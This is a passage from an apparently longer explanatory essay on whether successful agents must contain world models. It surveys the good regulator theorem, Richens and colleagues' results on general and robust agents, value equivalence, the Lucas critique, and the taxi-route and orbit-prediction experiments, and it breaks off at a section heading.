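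The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Its response R is then a function of the system's state S, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a state with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always giving the response that leads to the more common one, so it wasn't one of the most successful. If r₁ and r₂ lead to the same outcome, switching between them achieves nothing, and a simpler regulator would use only one.

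However, a function can give the same response to every state. If somebody nails the shutters of a greenhouse closed, it is dark inside whatever the weather, so the outcome has zero entropy. "Always closed" is a function of the weather, so the nailed shutters are a model of the weather by this definition. An outcome with low entropy can also be bad, as it is here, because the plants will die.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) criticises the proof for giving the regulator direct access to S, so that a regulator that merely copied S would count as modelling it. One can change the proof so that the regulator has to infer S from other data. Even then, it shows only that the regulator responds exactly as if it had first worked out S, which it may not have done. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a different assumption by letting the outcome depend partly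 on chance.

### Information kept for later tasks

Wentworth's repair adds a delay. The regulator receives some data, decides what to keep, and only later learns which task it faces. Keeping information uses resources, so the regulator should keep as little as it can while still making the best decision in every task it may face.

For example, a farmhand reads a long weather report in the morning and leaves herself a note to use in the afternoon, when she learns which job she has to decide about. The reports she gets imply a 10%, 30% or 60% chance of rain. If the job is always cutting hay, which is worth doing when the chance is below 50%, she can use the same note for 10% and 30%. If the job might also be painting a fence, which is worth doing only below 20%, she needs a different note for each of the three chances. Two reports that both imply 30% can still share a note, however different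 their wording, and they should, because keeping extra notes takes effort.

The best set of notes therefore distinguishes two reports exactly when they imply different chances. Wentworth proves this in general. If, for any two different probability distributions over the system's state, some possible task calls for different decisions, then the information the regulator keeps corresponds one-to-one with its probability distribution given the data. The varied tasks play the same role here as varied ticket prices did for a single credence.

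This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, though the farmhand could encode the weather in any way that keeps the states distinct, such as with a red, a blue and a green sticker. The theorem also requires her decisions to be the best possible, and nearly optimal ones might need less information. It also assumes that she already knows what rain does to hay and wet paint. It therefore shows that she must keep track of the weather, but not that she must learn the effects of her actions, unless one counts those effects as part of the state she tracks.

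### Agents that pursue sequences of goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about the effects of actions. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with probability P, which depends only on *s*, *a* and *s′* and doesn't change over time. There are at least two actions, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

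An environment's transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and a world model approximates this function. A complete world model predicts what would happen next if the agent took any of its actions in any state, including actions it never takes. It is therefore a set of counterfactual predictions, each covering one step.

A sub-goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several alternative sequences where completing any one of them is enough. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the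 chance that it won't find an engineer.

The agent is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every goal and every history of states and actions. Richens and colleagues assume that the rule is deterministic. They also assume that for every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside, how it learned, or whether its preferences are rational.

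Under these assumptions, somebody who knows only the policy can work out an estimate of every probability in the transition function, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways, both of which require it to raise a hand and then press the button ten times. If it raises its left hand, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and if it raises its right hand, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. Raising a hand is therefore a bet on the result, and the agent has to make it before the first press, so it can't learn the probability along the way.

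When *k* is 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most 6 times and a 65% chance of opening more often, so the best possible agent raises its right hand. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most 7 openings is 62%, so the agent raises its left hand. As *k* increases, the agent switches hands at 7, and 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7.

A less competent agent might switch at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely result only if that result is at least half as likely as the other. It can bet on "at most 6", at 35% against 65%, but not on "at most 5", at 15% against 85%. By the same reasoning, it can't switch later than 8. So the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8, even though the agent does only half as well as it could.

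The general bound follows from the same idea. Let X be the number of times the result occurs in N attempts, and let k* be the value at which the agent switches. The limit on failure means that X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or about 47% when δ is 0.1. A standard inequality, due to Chebyshev, says that X has a chance of at most 1/(1 + t²) of being *t* or more standard deviations above its mean, and the same goes for being below it. Putting these together, k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. The mean is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so dividing by N gives:

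error in k*/N ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the right state and acting there and one for the result, and the opening action uses one more. N attempts therefore need a depth of n = 2N + 1, and substituting this relation gives the bound in the theorem.

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at a depth of 101, which allows 50 attempts, and at most about 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. Making the bound ten times smaller requires goals about a hundred times deeper. An agent that makes very few mistakes reveals more than this bound implies, because for small δ and large *n* the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

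For predictions about actions, the theorem supports the claim that a map must match the territory, but this result depends largely on the agent's goals. An agent that can choose correctly between "at most 2,500 times in 5,000" and "more than 2,500 times" has to know the probability quite precisely, since the choice depends on little else. The theorem covers every threshold *k*, but few ordinary tasks require such fine distinctions. The maintenance robot might need to know only whether the repair is more likely to work than the search for an engineer.

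The proof assumes only that the agent is competent at a small family of goals like these, and Richens and colleagues suspect that many other families would also be sufficient. An agent that had learned such a set of simple tasks would, in principle, already have the knowledge it needs for any other task in the same environment.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. They used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. For the door, ten openings in a row have a probability of about 2.8%. Two failures in a row have a probability of 9% and three have 2.7%, so the best agent switches to the ten openings when the alternative goes from two failures to three. Solving for the probability at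 which the agent would be indifferent gives an estimate of about 0.72.

The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random action, with ten agents for each amount of experience. These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.104 |
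| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error up to a point, but increasing the depth from 50 to 600 makes little difference. This is probably because most of the remaining error comes from what the agents had learned, and deeper goals can't reveal knowledge they don't have.

Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth tested. The theorem gives no useful bound for such agents, because it assumes a limit on the failure rate for the worst goal. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities as long as the agents did well on average, which makes the result more relevant to real agents than the theorem alone suggests.

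The experiment shows that one can recover a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour alone, because the procedure had no access to the agent's own model. But all the agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment doesn't show that agents without a model end up acquiring one.

### What an agent can leave unlearned

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has goals it must achieve with its next action, even a perfect policy puts no limits on any transition probability. For example, an agent that wants a lamp lit should choose a switch that works 90% of the time over one that works 80% of the time, and should do the same if the figures are 20% and 10%. Their proof uses environments in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then as good as any other, so the agent's choice is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

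They conclude that such an agent doesn't need a world model. Like the engineer choosing between resistors, it still has to rank its actions correctly, and must do so for every set of states it might want to reach.

Agents with longer goals can still be ignorant of rare events. Suppose that pressing the button starts a fire once in a thousand presses. With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent might treat a fire as impossible. Even a perfect agent could appear to do so. It should bet on no fire in 50 presses, because the chance of that is 95%. It would have to change its bet only for 693 presses or more, when a fire becomes more likely than not.

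This is a gap in the argument that usefulness requires accuracy, because a rare event can matter a great deal. The goals in the theorem are all or nothing, and an agent counts as competent if it nearly always achieves them. A small chance of disaster lowers its success rate only slightly. If the measure of success counted a fire as a thousand times worse than an ordinary failure, the same ignorance could greatly lower the agent's score.

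The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same. If two variables in the state change together, the transition function generally doesn't determine which of them affects the other. That matters for a separate theorem about agents that must cope with changed conditions.

### Agents that randomise

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption that the agent is deterministic. A randomising agent can split its choices between the two alternatives, so Cifuentes looks at which one it favours with a probability above one half. As *k* increases, the agent must switch from favouring "more than *k*" to favouring "at most *k*", and the switching point again gives the estimate.

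This requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a fair coin will succeed half the time, whatever the probabilities are. The best any agent can do is succeed every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never above 1/2, even though it knows nothing about its environment. The original theorem allows any failure rate below 1, and Richens and colleagues conclude from it that even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The coin-tosser shows that this stronger conclusion depends on the agent being deterministic.

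When δ is smaller, randomising doesn't help the agent avoid learning much. Cifuentes's error bound for N attempts is

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.12 for 50 attempts and 0.009 for 5,000. For a deterministic agent, the corresponding limits are 0.075 and 0.0075.

Cifuentes also weakens the assumption that the agent is general. The goals in the original proof have very many alternatives, because ten presses of the button can produce 1,024 sequences of results. He shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, with an error that shrinks roughly as log(n)/n. He extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, a problem Richens and colleagues had left open.

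### Agents that have to remember where they are

In these theorems, the agent acts in one fixed environment, and its policy can be tailored to that environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that may be in any of several environments and is not told which. The agent has to work out which one it is in from what it sees, and store the answer in its memory.

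Suppose two office buildings have identical corridors, but at a certain junction the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent at the junction can't tell the buildings apart by looking, so it can reliably get out of both only if its memory differs between them. Yamin and colleagues prove this and calculate the minimum difference. If a wrong turn carries a penalty of 1, it might count as 0.8 from the starting point, because later losses matter less. An agent that always reaches the junction and loses at most 0.1 on average in each building can then take the wrong turn at most 12.5% of the time in either one. The probabilities of its memory states at the junction must therefore differ between the buildings by at least 1 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.75, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.

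If the same actions are good enough in both buildings for all of the agent's goals, the agent can treat the two as the same building, however much they differ otherwise.

A second theorem gives conditions for recovering the probabilities of what happens next from the agent's memory. It adds goals that serve as probes: for each one, the value of an action equals the average of some quantity over the possible next states. Anyone who can estimate all these values from the memory can also estimate the corresponding probabilities. This is less surprising than the first theorem, because predicting such averages is already close to knowing what the actions do. It is harder to establish whether an agent's actual goals would ever require it to predict them.

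### When different models serve equally well

One can also start with the agent's tasks and ask which models would be good enough for them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that plan with a model. A planner usually works with value functions, which assign each state a number for how good it is to be there. To evaluate a policy π, it repeatedly looks one step ahead, using a calculation called the Bellman update:

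new value of *s* = E[ r + γ v(S′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, S′ is the next state, v is the current value function, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the actions π might take and the states the model predicts. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every state with any policy and function from those sets, which makes them interchangeable for that planner.

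Suppose an office can send for a parcel by post or by courier. These are the chances of where it will end up:

| | Front desk | Loading bay | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Courier | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Post, according to a false model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Someone who only wants the parcel to reach the building values the desk and the bay at 1 and a lost parcel at 0. The post is then worth 0.8 and the courier 0.9. The false model also gives 0.8 for the post, as does every model in which the chances of the desk and the bay add up to 0.8. This person could merge the desk and the bay into a single state, "arrived", and still get the same values for the post and the courier.

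The true and false models give different values for a second goal. Suppose a visitor will collect the parcel from the front desk, so delivery there is worth 1 and delivery anywhere else is worth 0. The post is now worth 0.5 and the courier 0.2, but the false model puts the post at 0.1. An agent that uses the false model will choose the courier, with a regret of 0.3. Only the true model of the post gives the right values for both goals, because the chance of delivery to the desk must be 0.5 and the two arrival chances must add up to 0.8.

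A third goal, to have the parcel at the loading bay, would not constrain the model further. Its value function is the first minus the second, so a model that is right about those is also right about it. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that a new function has no effect if it is a weighted sum of old ones. When the sets of policies and functions are rich enough, only the true model is left.

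They also give a limit on how quickly this happens. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used, a transition function has 1,900 probabilities that can vary freely. If the policies together cover all the actions, ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 free, and twenty leave none. An agent with only a few goals can therefore be wrong in many ways about what its actions would do.

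Value equivalence rules out a model that overrates every option equally, even though such a model would still lead to good choices. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it uses only the agent's choices, but it requires a very large range of goals.

For an agent with limited capacity, the model that fits the world best overall may be less useful than one that fits badly. Suppose the office can hold only one of two models of the post, the false one in the table or one that puts the chances at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The second is much closer to the truth and would fit a long record of deliveries better. But it gives the parcel a 0.75 probability of arriving, while the model in the table gives the correct 0.8. If a rival service delivers 78% of the time, the office will make the right choice only if it uses the model in the table.

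Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting a model to the record of what happened can miss an available model that is exactly value-equivalent. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that they also showed, with the same limited capacity, models learned for their intended use can outperform those learned in the usual way. So an agent that lacks the capacity for a complete map may do better with one that matches the territory only where its goals require. But that map may fail when the goals change, as the false model of the post does once the visitor is coming.

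### Recoverable and represented models

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Suppose an agent is an enormous printed table that lists an action for every combination of goal and history. If the table is good enough, anyone can find the rows where the first action switches from one bet to the other and work out the transition probabilities. But no row contains a probability, and looking up an action doesn't involve predicting anything, so the agent doesn't represent the model that can be recovered from its behaviour.

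One reply is that nobody could build this table. With 10 possible sub-goals there are 1,000 sequences of three, and since a goal can be any collection of alternative sequences, there are about 10³⁰¹ goals of that depth. A real agent that could handle all of them would have to work out its actions from something much more compact. Wentworth's repair uses a similar argument, in which the need to save storage makes the regulator keep only a probability distribution. However, the theorem's proof needs only a small family of goals, and a table covering just those would be far smaller. The size of the full table is a good reason to think that very general agents represent a model of some kind, but the theorem doesn't imply that they do, and the compact form might not look much like a list of transition probabilities.

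The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look at it instead of representing it. That works for the current state, which the agent in the theorem sees at every step. But looking at a button doesn't show how often it would open the door. The agent needs that information, in whatever form, before it bets.

Researchers have to look inside an agent for evidence that it consults a model. Richens and colleagues describe how this is done with neural networks. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to, say, the position on a game board, and then alter those patterns. If the network then makes moves that suit the altered position, the patterns play a role in its decisions. This method can also find knowledge that isn't evident from behaviour. An agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and its poor choices could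 then make the model impossible to recover from its policy.

Some researchers use "model" in a way that makes the distinction less important. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) allows that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model, but shows that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task in terms of a model. This result applies to more agents than the theorem by Richens and colleagues, but it tells us less about each of them because the observer supplies the interpretation.

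How much this matters to Wentworth's argument depends on what counts as an agent's counterfactual prediction. The printed table acts just as it would if it had accurate predictions about the door, so a recoverable model is enough to explain its success. But the table can't be used to look up how likely the door is to open, and it can't apply that information to a task that isn't already in one of its rows. An observer who had recovered the probabilities could do both. If a map is something an agent consults when it considers what would happen, then the table succeeds without one.

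The theorem also doesn't explain how the recovered model becomes accurate. Richens and colleagues point out that one can assume the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, instead of assuming it succeeds in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error, whether or not the model is true. An agent that wrongly believed the door opened 20% of the time would switch hands at 2 instead of 7, and an observer would correctly conclude that it believed 0.2. This mistake would make the agent bet badly if someone gave it these goals, but would do it no harm otherwise.

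## Predicting the effects of changes requires the right causal structure

A model can fit everything an agent has observed and still fail when something changes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this was a general problem for governments, which used statistical models of past data to predict the effects of new policies. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships the model relies on.

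Suppose that output responds only to inflation people did not expect:

y = 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Here *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is the inflation rate, and πᵉ is the rate people expect. For many years the central bank aims for 2% and people expect 2%, while actual inflation varies between 0% and 4%. Output is 1% below normal when inflation is 0%, and 1% above normal when it is 4%. An economist who fits a line to these data gets y = 0.5π − 1, which matches every observation exactly. By this rule, 5% inflation would raise output to 1.5% above normal.

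| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output according to the fitted rule | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation rises by surprise | 5% | 2% | +1.5% | +1.5% |
| The bank aims for 5% and people expect it | 5% | 5% | +1.5% | 0 |
| The bank returns to 2% but people still expect 5% | 2% | 5% | 0 | −1.5% |

The rule correctly predicts the effect of a single surprise, but not the effect of a policy of 5% inflation once people have adjusted to it. If the government thinks each point of inflation above 2% is as bad as losing 0.2% of output, the policy is then a net loss equivalent to 0.6% of output a year, but the rule predicts a net gain of 0.9%.

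More data from the same period would not have revealed the mistake, because the true equation and the fitted rule are identical as long as πᵉ is 2. Like the two models of the resistor's supply, they differ in what stays fixed when something else changes.

Even the true equation might predict the effects of some changes but not others. Lucas's work suggested that firms respond less to a surprise when inflation is erratic, because they learn not to read much into rising prices. If so, a policy that made inflation less steady would shrink the 0.5.

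### An agent that copes with changes

Lucas's argument shows that a model with the wrong causal structure can fail after a change, but it leaves open whether an agent could cope well with changes without having the right structure. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes well with changes must have the right structure.

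In the barometer example, 20 of every 100 days are stormy, and the needle reads low on 18 of them and on 8 of the 80 calm days. Each morning a harbour master looks at the needle and decides whether to close the harbour. She is right if she closes it on a stormy day or leaves it open on a calm one. If she closes it whenever the needle is low, she is right on 90 days in 100. Suppose she then learns that the needle has jammed at low. If she keeps following it, she will close the harbour every day and be right on only 20 days in 100, but if she ignores it and leaves the harbour open, she will be right on 80. To cope with this change, an agent has to know that the needle does not affect the weather.

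In the theorem, the agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on some variables in its environment. These variables form a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent may observe only a few of the variables.

Richens and Everitt represent a change in the environment, or shift, as an intervention on one or more variables. The intervention can fix a variable at one value, as when the needle jams, or replace each value with another, as when somebody reverses the dial. How it changes a variable must not depend on the values of the others, so that one can describe the interventions without already knowing the graph. Making storms depend on the needle, for instance, would create a loop if storms already affected the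 needle. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which chance determines which of several interventions occurs.

The agent's policy specifies what it does for each observation and shift. Its regret under every shift must be at most δ. If δ is zero, then for almost all decision problems of this kind, someone who knows the policy and the utility function can work out the graph and all its probabilities. The graph includes every variable that influences the utility, even if only through what the agent sees. If δ is above zero, they can recover an approximate model, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ.

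### How the switching points reveal the graph

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the harbour master thinks a storm is when the needle is jammed at low. She leaves the harbour open, which shows only that she puts the chance below one half. The observer then describes a second intervention, in which the needle is jammed at low and a storm is certain. If the first intervention happens with probability *q* and the second happens otherwise, the chance of a storm is

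0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

She should close the harbour when this is above one half, which happens when *q* is below 0.625. If the observer varies *q* and sees her switch at 0.625, he can calculate her original figure as 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 0.2.

She also switches at 0.625 if the needle is jammed at high, so the observer gets 0.2 again and concludes that moving the needle makes no difference to storms. But if the needle normally shows the air pressure perfectly, the chance of a storm is 69% when the pressure is forced low and about 3% when it is forced high. She switches at different points in these two cases, so the pressure must affect storms. To find out whether it does so directly, the observer would fix all the other variables too.

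He can then ask what affects the pressure. Suppose the pressure is low on 40% of winter days. He finds from the harbour master's winter choices that she puts the chance of a storm at 29.3%. He already knows the chances of a storm at low and high pressure, so he can work out that the pressure must be low 40% of the time. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the same intuition. An agent that can keep control of its utility despite disturbances must know how the direct causes of the utility affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on back up the graph.

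If the harbour master makes mistakes, so that her regret can be as high as 0.1, she might switch anywhere between 0.5625 and 0.6875, and the observer can only place her figure between 11% and 27%. If jamming the needle raised the chance of a storm from 20% to 25%, this test might not reveal it. Richens and Everitt accept that an observer may fail to recover weak causal links from an agent with some regret. They also tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to see how the errors depended on the limit on regret.

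### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is told what has changed. They argue that this does not weaken the result, because an agent that can manage without the information could ignore it. But they also assume that the agent must do well immediately, without practice. If a harbour master had a few weeks to experiment after the needle jammed, she would find that staying open works better, whatever she believed about barometers. An agent that has time to relearn after each change therefore needs less causal knowledge than one that has to get it right the first time.

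The range of shifts includes every mixture of interventions on every variable, even interventions nobody could carry out, such as imposing a storm regardless of the pressure. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts would reveal a less complete model.

The best policy must also depend on the environment, since an agent has nothing to learn if one action is always best. "Almost all" excludes some finely balanced cases. For example, if a variable makes rainfall more erratic without changing the average, and the agent's utility depends only on the average, we can't infer that variable's effect from the agent's choices.

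Finally, the agent's decision must not affect any other variable that its utility depends on. The harbour master, who can't change the weather, meets this condition, as does a doctor who only has to make a diagnosis. Lucas's central bank does not, because its choice of target changes what people expect and so changes output.

Within these limits, the theorem gives some unexpected support to the idea of a convergently useful map. In the theorem about sequences of goals, an agent needed an accurate model because it had very many goals. Here the agent has only one goal, but it needs an accurate model because it faces many different changes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with the causal model can find the best policy for any other utility that depends on the same variables, under any of these shifts. For example, a harbour master who had only ever cared about the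 harbour would know enough about storms to tell a farmer when to cut hay. If the agent's model is slightly wrong, its regret is also small.

A system may need the right causal structure but be unable to learn it from its data. Suppose a system learns to recognise a disease from records of patients and their symptoms. The disease causes the symptoms, but the same records could have come from a world in which the symptoms caused the disease. After some changes, such as the introduction of a drug that suppresses the symptoms, the correct diagnosis would differ between the two worlds. Richens and Everitt conclude that, without further assumptions about how the data arose, no method that learns from the records alone can guarantee good results under all such changes.

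### Decisions that affect the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the theorem to agents whose decisions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of a system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system is meant to keep the grass wet but save water when rain would be enough. The sprinkler affects the system's utility partly by wetting the grass, an indirect effect that the original theorem does not allow.

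The workshop paper replaces the old assumption with several others. The observer has to know which variables the decision directly affects, the probabilities of those effects, and what else influences those variables. He can recover the rest of the graph from the agent's policies if they are optimal under every shift. In one example, a variable B affects another variable A, and A is 0 with probability 0.7 when somebody sets B to 0. The agent scores 1 for matching A. It switches its action at q = 5/7, from which the observer can calculate the probability of 0.7.

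The extension therefore takes the immediate effects of the agent's own actions as given. For the central bank, these include the response of expectations to the target, which Lucas said the statistical models got wrong. The method recovers later effects, such as how output responds to a gap between actual and expected inflation. The agent must have adapted to both kinds of effect, but the observer can infer only the later ones from its choices.

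Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply their method to agents that make a series of decisions, including agents that see only part of their environment. They show that when several agents share an environment, one of them can be enough to reveal the causal model, which researchers can then use to work out the best policies for the others.

The effect of a change can also depend on when it is made. They describe a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has no noticeable effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. Someone who applied their method to two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation and soil moisture are unrelated. That conclusion would be wrong in the dry season, much as the fitted rule for output fails once expectations change.

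### Taxi routes and detours

An early experiment shows that a neural network can make accurate predictions even when its internal map is far from accurate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan, using records of taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. The training examples did not include the map itself.

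One network was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths (to imitate traffic), and a third on random routes. All three gave legal routes between 96% and 99% of the time for pairs of places that had not appeared together in their training data, and the first found the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that the directions implied. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers also added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, and the map they reconstructed from those was much closer to the real one. Occasional errors in otherwise correct directions therefore don't explain the network's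 map on their own.

They tested the consequences by adding detours. At each step there was some chance that the experimenters would replace the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. They made sure that the car could still reach its destination. These are the percentages of routes that remained legal and arrived:

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on routes with varied street lengths | Trained on random routes |
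|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes would include one, and about a third failed. So a single detour was probably enough to make most of those routes fail. The detour did not change the streets, but it put the car somewhere a car on the shortest route would never be.

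Vafa and colleagues take the failures as evidence that an incoherent map makes a model fragile, but the third network handled a detour at every second step even though its implied map was incoherent. In about half the cases tested, it also failed to treat two routes to the same place as leaving the same options open. Its map was better than the others' in one respect, since it distinguished different situations very well. It was also trained on far more routes, which passed through all sorts of places on the way to a destination. Its larger size can't fully explain its success, because the network trained on varied street lengths was just as large and did worst of all.

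They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games kept making legal moves after the experimenters changed some of its moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Orbits without gravity

The same group later looked at planets. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict their positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the forces on them and applied to problems beyond orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that had learned to do what Kepler did would also have learned something like Newton's laws. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 would mean no error.)

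The researchers then gave the network a small amount of further training on a new task, which was to predict the force on each planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws should have found this easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The model's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's formula in all five samples.

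This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the network. A light planet's path barely depends on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the network can learn little about the mass from positions alone. But that would not explain why several of the recovered formulas leave out the distance, which the network could work out from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead by taking a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello and training it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network tended to treat positions as alike if they allowed the same moves. It had learned the distinctions its original task required, as the organisms with few goals did in the simulations of perception.

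*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the failure with orbits and notes that its cause was still unclear. The failure shows that nearly perfect prediction is possible without the structure that produced the data, but it doesn't show that networks in general can't find the law. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a different kind of network did recover the law from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. Their own networks were also small and trained on one kind of data, so the results are poor evidence about what much larger systems have learned.

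### A match only for the changes an agent must survive

One could object that this shows only that a useful map must be right about the changes the agent has to cope with, not that it must match the territory in general. A harbour master who believes that barometers cause storms can still predict them as long as the barometer's needle never jams, and a central bank can rely on the fitted rule as long as it never changes its target.

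This reading of the theorem is correct, because the theorem's conclusion is strong due to the enormous range of shifts in its premise. The reading also fits Yamin and colleagues' result about the two office buildings, which an agent has to tell apart only where they call for different actions. People seem to manage with partial models too. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) observes that a causal model is useful to an agent only as far as it leads to useful actions, and that people often rely on incomplete and approximate models.

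The taxi experiment also supports the objection. The network trained on random routes handled most detours even though its map did not match the city. It needed information about which turns were possible from its current location, and it could have that without a consistent map of the streets.

However, the objection is weaker for an agent that faces many possible changes. Suppose an environment has ten variables, each with two values, and somebody may fix any of them or leave them alone, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. An agent could store a separate rule for each, but if no variable has more than two direct causes, a causal model needs at most 40 probabilities to cover them all. It can also be used to predict the effects of combinations the agent has never met. Compactness does not make the right structure strictly necessary, though, and it matters less when the agent knows in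 advance that only a few changes will be relevant. Which changes a model should cover therefore depends on its purpose.

An agent that makes choices has to predict the effects of some changes, because each option it considers is itself an intervention. The central bank has to predict what a 5% target would do even if nothing else in the economy ever changes. But it can be wrong about the size of every effect in its model and still reject the new target, as long as it knows that people will come to expect the higher inflation. If expectations catch up with the target, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and the gain in output is zero whether the true coefficient is 0.5 or 5.

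## Which parts of the world a model can leave out

A map can match the territory without containing everything in it. A street map of New York leaves out almost everything about the city, including the heights of the buildings and the people in them, but these omissions don't make it a worse street map. Another of Wentworth's posts, *Cartographic Processes*, defines a map as matching the territory if one can translate some class of questions about the territory into questions about the map, and the answers from the map reliably predict the true ones. For a street map, these questions include how far apart two corners are and which streets connect them.

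A model's query class is the set of questions that someone wants it to answer correctly. Under this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a map matches the territory without first specifying which questions the map is for.

### Questions that share their information

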